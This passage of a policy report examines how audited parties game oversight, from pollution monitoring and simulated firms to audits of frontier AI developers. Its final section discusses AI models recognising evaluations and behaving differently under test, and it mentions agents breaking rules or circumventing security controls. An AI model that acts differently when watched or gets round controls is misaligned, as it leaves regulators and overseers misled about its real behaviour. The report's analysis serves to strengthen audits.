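| Rounds 5 and 9, and every later round after a gap above 4 points | 4 | Never flagged | Never flagged |

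Choosing the rounds at random did not help when the company knew the dates. When Burnat and Davidson kept the dates secret, the company could no longer use off-audit drift, so the researchers tested two other strategies. A company that overstated its figure in every round lasted 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed the audit dates and reported honestly only on those dates lasted 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. The company that guessed was likely to be caught, because it had only a 1 in 495 chance of picking all four audited rounds out of 12.

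Secret audit dates would not solve attrition, because the auditor misses it even in the rounds it checks. A minimum sample size did solve it, but this rule would also flag an honest company that has only 300 cases to report. Burnat and Davidson did not test the two measures together. Under their detection rule, the combination should catch a company that uses either trick to hide a 5-point overstatement.

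Against attrition, the auditor found a 5-point gap in round 5 and escalated to checking every later round, but it could not flag any of the reports because each gap was within the wide margin for 100 cases. Against off-audit drift, the auditor found no gap in rounds 5 or 9, so it never escalated. Escalation worked better against ordinary drift, where it left four rounds unchecked, compared with eight under an audit every third round.

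The other two strategies fell in between. With an audit every third round, the auditor flagged cherry-picking after 2.7 rounds on average and delay after 6.4. Delay was hard to spot partly because the true figure was as likely to rise as to fall, so an old figure was often close to the new one. If a system were steadily getting worse, old figures would always make it look better than it was.

More audits also mean more false alarms. In 16.5% to 19.5% of runs with an honest company and ordinary sampling error, the auditor wrongly flagged at least one report over four audits. A stricter threshold cut this to 6.5% or less, but detecting cherry-picking then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7. Regulators face the same trade-off when they backtest banks' risk models.

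The rule also applies to each report separately, so a company that covers 1,000 cases in each report and always overstates its figure by 3 points would pass every audit. An auditor who pooled four such audits would have 4,000 cases and a margin of about 1.5 points, small enough to reveal the overstatement.

The benchmark shows which weaknesses a company could exploit under these assumptions, but not how often real companies do so. Burnat and Davidson chose the 5-point overstatement and the tenfold cut in cases to make the strategies work, rather than estimating them from platforms' behaviour. They gave the company no profits or penalties, so the results do not show which strategy it would prefer, or whether being caught would change its behaviour. Their auditor also learns the exact truth at every audit, which few real auditors can do.

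### Cleaner air on monitored days

Field evidence indicates that people respond to a published schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep particle pollution below national limits. Many monitors need staff to collect filters and send them to a laboratory, so the EPA lets hundreds of sites take samples only one day in six. It publishes the dates before the year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five days in every six when sites took no samples. Around 1,193 sites, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weather and traffic have no natural six-day cycle that could explain this gap. Zou found no such gap around sites that sampled every day, and where there was a gap, it disappeared after the site closed.

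The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution had been above the annual limit the month before. A gap of that size would make the average reading about 5.5% too low, because the five dirtier days in each cycle go unrecorded. The regulator also most needs an accurate figure for counties close to the limit.

Counties face the penalties, so local governments have a reason to act. Zou found that they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. That amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can explain only a small part of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which can shift production more easily because they often run below capacity. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with some polluters cutting back on monitored days.

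The company in Burnat and Davidson's benchmark changes its report, but in Zou's study the pollution itself changed. A second instrument at the same site on the same day would therefore have confirmed the monitor's reading. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would have exposed the problem only if inspectors had come on a different day.

Zou points out that the obvious remedy, secret random dates, is difficult when each sample takes so much fieldwork. Even a random calendar drawn up at the start of the year might leak, since local governments are involved. More frequent monitoring may be easier. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year with sampling every sixth day and $41,000 with daily sampling.

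### When firms and the regulator both learn

Unlike Burnat and Davidson's company, which follows a fixed plan, the simulated firms in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) learn from experience. Each market has 80 firms, which repeatedly choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They find profitable strategies by trial and error and by copying profitable rivals. The simulation tests what happens when a regulator replaces a vague rule with one clear enough for software to check.

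The table shows the share of firms just inside the legal limit, first by their actual conduct and then by the score the regulator sees. The harm figures are on the simulation's own scale.

| Type of rule | Actual conduct just inside the limit | Regulator's score just inside the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
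| Clear, with ordinary updates | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Clear, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 |
| Clear, with updates, an outcome check and random audit margins | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

Firms moved towards the limit once they could see where it was. The regulator's score rose by 12 percentage points, but actual conduct moved by only about four. Much of the apparent change came from more precise measurement, so a regulator that tightened the rule in response to its score would be reacting partly to the improvement in measurement.

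In ordinary updates, the regulator changed the limit or the audit rate when it observed more harm or more firms near the limit, and firms then searched for the new limit. These updates barely affected how closely firms approached the limit, and harm fell slightly. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better on both measures, but it changed the rules far more, scoring 3.1 on He's index of rule changes, compared with 0.24 for ordinary updates. Companies and courts would find it hard to cope with so much change.

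The most effective design added an outcome check and random audit margins. The outcome check triggered a review when there were signs of actual harm, even if the firm had complied with the letter of the rule. The random margins made it harder for a firm to predict how close to the limit it could go before it attracted an audit. A smaller set of runs tested the design with each addition removed in turn.

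| Design | Consumer harm |
|---|---|
| Both additions | 0.177 |
| Outcome check only | 0.179 |
| Random audit margins only | 0.197 |
| Both removed, with a third more audits | 0.196 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the outcome check. The comparison somewhat overstates the check's benefit, because the regulator intervened against firms about twice as often with the check as without it, although the number of audits stayed the same. The check also works only if the regulator can observe harm, even if late and imprecisely. A regulator could plausibly do so for defective products, but it would be harder for an AI system whose failures leave no record outside the company.

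He chose the costs, profits and harms of each strategy instead of estimating them from a real industry, and some assumptions lead fairly directly to the results. For example, simulated firms copy one another more readily when rules are clearer. When He made only the regulator's measurements clearer, the share of firms just inside the limit was 0.376, close to the figure for vague rules. The effect also depends on what counts as "just inside". With a band almost twice as wide, clear rules raised the share by about one percentage point instead of four. The simulation shows that clear rules can draw firms towards the limit under certain conditions, but not how often they do. He does not treat it as an argument for vague rules.

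### Passing a test by mixing failing models

Some requirements can be gamed no matter how often the auditor checks or how many cases it sees. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can test an AI system's outputs but cannot look inside it. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and its licence then limits its earnings according to the system's test results. The regulator wants terms under which every compliant company expects a profit and every non-compliant one expects a loss, so that non-compliant companies choose not to enter.

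Singh and colleagues prove that such terms exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. A technical condition also applies to cases exactly on the boundary. Worst-group accuracy, meaning a system's accuracy for the group it serves least well, fails the mixture requirement. Suppose the law requires at least 70% accuracy for each of two equally large groups, and a company has two models.

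| System | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| A or B, chosen at random for each user | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both models break the rule, but the company can comply without improving either one by tossing a coin to decide which model answers each user.

The same problem affects checklists, in which a system fails if it misses any one item. A company with two models that fail different items may be able to pass the list by mixing them. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated a regulator that had banned three specific patterns of results. A provider that mixed the three equally produced a fourth pattern and obtained a licence. When the regulator tested against every mixture of the banned patterns, the provider had no reason to enter the market.

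Whether the coin toss counts as gaming is debatable. Users in both groups do get the right answer 75% of the time, so a regulator that cares only about average service to each group might accept it. But a regulator that wants companies to repair their models would be misled, because every answer still comes from a model that fails the standard.

Both remedies that Singh and colleagues suggest have a drawback. The regulator could set a minimum for average accuracy across the groups, because a mixture can never have a higher average than the best model in it. But with a minimum of 70%, model A would pass on its own while serving group 2 badly. Alternatively, the regulator could reject any system whose results might come from a mixture of failing models. It would then also reject an honest company whose single model is 75% accurate for both groups, because its test results would look the same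 as the mixture's. An auditor with access to the system itself could tell the honest company from one using a mixture.

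## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

An auditor can examine the inside of an AI system only if the company grants access. New York City was among the first to require companies to undergo AI audits, in this case of the software employers use to screen job applicants, but few companies published one.

### New York City's hiring-software law

Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

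impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool fits this description and doesn't have to disclose its decision. An employer that disliked its impact ratio therefore had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply.

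Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. An outsider could not tell whether each of the other 373 employers had ignored the law, used no software the law covers, or read its definition of that software narrowly.

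The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement, covering the two years to June 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

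Frontier AI laws are less exposed to this problem because they use computing power and revenue to determine which companies they cover, and only a handful qualify. But a developer still decides for itself whether an incident is serious enough to report, and, like a New York employer, it can keep that decision private.

### What developers must do or have promised

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. A developer is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

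The US federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will work with an "independent external auditor" to assess its internal controls, and that a committee of its board will evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated the first version, according to Semafor reporting cited in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity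 incident notices* (Duball).

On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a board review by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies settle the standards for the controls being audited. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

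| | New York City's hiring law | EU code of practice | US accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The employer or the software's vendor | The developer, from qualified evaluators | The developer |
| Who pays? | The employer or vendor | The developer, in practice | The developer |
| What may the auditor see? | Data on which applicants the tool selected | The model, including versions with fewer safeguards | Whatever the developer agrees to |
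| Does anyone re-check the work? | Not routinely | The European Commission can test the model itself | No re-check announced |
| Who receives the findings? | The public, in summary | The EU's AI Office | A committee of the developer's board |

In all three schemes the audited company, or its supplier, chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The EU scheme is the strongest because the regulator receives the evaluators' findings and can run its own tests. The US accord may help directors supervise their managers, but it gives the government no right to read the audits.

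The same five questions apply to Illinois. Requiring auditors by law to be independent achieves little if the developer can replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. Illinois has until 2028 to arrange for someone to repeat part of each auditor's work.

### Levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can describe anything from a week of reading company documents to permanent access to a company's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much an audit can establish. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

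Such a label would have made METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in easier to interpret. Under the limits they had agreed with OpenAI, the reviewers could establish a good deal about what the agents did but very little about how the company was run.

The level measures how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit might earn a high level even if it showed that a developer's controls don't work. If customers or insurers treated a high level as a mark of safety, developers would have reason to buy the cheapest audit that earned it. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting the required level according to how dangerous the developer's models are, and by publishing the main findings with the level.

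Higher levels depend on access, and auditors with access can find a lot. In 2026, for example, outside testers found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an auditor with full access to the files needs employees to explain which logs exist and what they mean. METR's technical contact at OpenAI during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. On 1 October, two days after the White House accord, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside safety evaluators.

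OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face case (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

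The three employees dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was still writing its policies as the work went on. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

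In Wang's case, by contrast, she said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Neither side has published enough evidence for outsiders to decide between these accounts. A developer has good reasons to control what information leaves the company, since a careless disclosure could expose security weaknesses or a customer's data. But if the rules were unclear, other employees may now play safe and tell auditors less than they are allowed to. Korbak and colleagues also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving METR and other auditors less access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing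 access like an employee's.

Developers and auditors could avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an audit, what employees may disclose. The auditor should have several contacts, so that losing one does not end the work. The company could be required to notify the regulator if it dismisses or disciplines any of these contacts during the audit, and the regulator could then ask why. The company would still be free to punish real misconduct.

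### Whistleblowers as a second channel

Employees can also report concerns directly to the government. California's SB 53 strengthened protection for those who do, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a developer has broken the law, for instance by failing to report a critical safety incident, can tell the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update the employee every month on their response, and inform their board every quarter.

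SB 53's whistleblower protection is weaker for an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. It then covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must meet SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Under New York's whistleblower law, significant harm to one person can be enough.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's protections. But LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, though a court may have to decide.

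Critics also doubt that the law would deter a large company. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI expects employee lawsuits to be the greater deterrent, because a court can award damages and order the company to stop. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the remedies are ambiguous and that the law's many qualifications will make cases long and expensive.

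These rules do not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often hire them to test models. The rules protect disclosures to the government or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. METR is neither, so the law would not clearly protect an employee who disclosed a problem to it. California could close both gaps by protecting auditors and anyone who answers their questions in good faith.

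Whistleblowers are especially useful for targeted audits because they can tell a regulator where to look. Regulators cannot use their reports to estimate how common a problem is, because the reports depend on who happened to notice something and was willing to risk a career by reporting it.

### What to sample when only a few companies qualify

The IRS can select thousands of tax returns at random for audit. A regulator with six frontier developers would learn little from auditing two chosen at random, but an auditor can sample the many records each developer produces.

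| What the auditor samples | What the sample can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of AI agents at work | How often agents break rules in ordinary use | Very rare events, and actions the logs do not record |
| Deployments | What customers use the model for, and with which safeguards | Copies running outside the developer's systems |
| Closed incident files | Whether the developer judged cause and severity correctly | Incidents for which nobody opened a file |
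| Decisions not to report | Whether the developer applies the legal threshold correctly | Decisions missing from the log |

Random samples of raw logs can reveal common problems but usually miss rare ones. If one agent session in 100,000 involves a serious breach, an auditor who reads 3,000 sessions has a 3% chance of seeing one. Developers can screen every session with software, and the auditor can then concentrate on the flagged sessions, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the software misses.

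Decisions not to report are a better target, because someone has already judged each event to be worth considering. Suppose the law required a developer to log every such decision with its reasons. The auditor draws 300 at random, reviews the evidence behind each, and finds that all 300 were correct. If a share *e* of all the decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about

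(1 − *e*)^300

If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no wrong decisions is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A higher error rate would make that result less likely, so an auditor who finds no wrong decisions in the sample can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A single wrong decision in the sample would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

Even with an error rate below 1%, there could be nearly 100 incidents in a log of 10,000 decisions that the developer should have reported but didn't. The auditor should therefore check every decision about the most serious events and use the random sample for the others. The 1% limit holds only if the auditor recognises every wrong decision. If auditors overlooked one in five, the limit would rise to about 1.25%.

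Most importantly, the log must be complete. A developer could get a perfect result by never logging the decisions it would rather not defend. To test for this, the auditor can draw alerts at random from the developer's monitoring system and check that each led to a recorded decision. The auditor can do the same with complaints from outsiders. An auditor at OpenAI could also check that every notice the company sent to an affected organisation has a matching file. Neither alerts nor complaints would reveal an event that the monitoring missed and no outsider noticed.

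The auditor should choose the sample only after the developer has handed over a fixed copy of the log, so that nobody can alter the selected cases first. For a regulator, the borderline decisions may be more valuable than the error rate. California's officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, and they learned of it only because the companies made it public. With a sample of decisions not to report, they could see what else falls below the threshold and whether they had set it at the right level.

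### Secrecy, scarce auditors and cost

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The worry is reasonable, but it mainly justifies limits on where auditors work and what they may take away. Auditors can read logs on the developer's own machines, at its premises, and send the regulator their findings without the underlying code. Confidentiality should not cover the existence of a serious finding, because the developer could then use it to hide a bad report.

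The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Only a few organisations have experience of investigating a frontier developer, too few for assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat did, to make much difference, and six companies are now trying to hire auditors in the same month. An evaluator may also depend on a developer for early access to its next model, so it can have a reason to be lenient even if it takes no fee. It could still help to have developers pay into a common fund and a second team repeat some of the tests, as in Gujarat. Some of the work also requires no rare expertise. For example, checking whether a decision matches a legal definition is closer to ordinary compliance work than to AI research.

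That part of an audit would also be cheap. If each of the 300 decisions took two hours to review at $300 an hour, the review would cost $180,000, less than 0.04% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer under California's law. Testing the models would cost far more, mostly for computing and the time of the developer's engineers. It could also delay a release, which may concern the company more than the expense.

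### Models that behave differently under test

More access and more money for auditors would not by themselves solve the problem that an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) compares AI evaluations with the emissions tests that Volkswagen cheated until 2015, using software that recognised a test and changed how the car ran during it. A developer could build an AI system that does the same. But a model can also learn to adjust its behaviour to test conditions without anyone intending it, and there is evidence that frontier models can recognise an evaluation and even work out its purpose. The regulator could then be misled about how the model behaves in use, even if the developer is honest and the auditor reports the results accurately.

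Gasser and colleagues argue that AI is more prone to Goodhart's law than schools or carmakers are, because benchmark results feed directly into what the model learns to do, without anyone having to study the test and devise a way around it. This overstates the risk for some audits. A result can change a model only if the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between versions, so a private test that an auditor uses once gives the model little to adapt to. However, a model that has learned what tests generally look like might recognise even a new one.

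They consider harder tests necessary but only a temporary fix. They want regulators to check regularly whether each test still measures the risk it was designed for. Warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and test questions that turn up in training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4. They also recommend using several evaluators with different incentives and adding sunset clauses, under which a test lapses unless someone shows that it still works.

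Several evaluators would be less likely to err in the same direction, especially if a developer paid one and a regulator or insurer paid another, but the shortage of auditors makes this difficult. Sunset clauses also have a drawback, because a regulator that keeps replacing its tests cannot easily tell whether models are becoming safer. It could run the old and new tests side by side for a year, as the EU did when it changed its emissions test for cars.

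The most direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated but monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. Auditors could help to fill this gap by sampling logs at random. Suppose a model tries to get around a security control in 1 of 1,000 test tasks, but in 12 of 1,000 similar tasks sampled from ordinary use. The test result would then be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use, much as drivers' fuel purchases showed that laboratory figures were a poor guide to cars' fuel consumption on the road. The auditor would have to match the tasks carefully, because real work may simply give the model more opportunities to misbehave.
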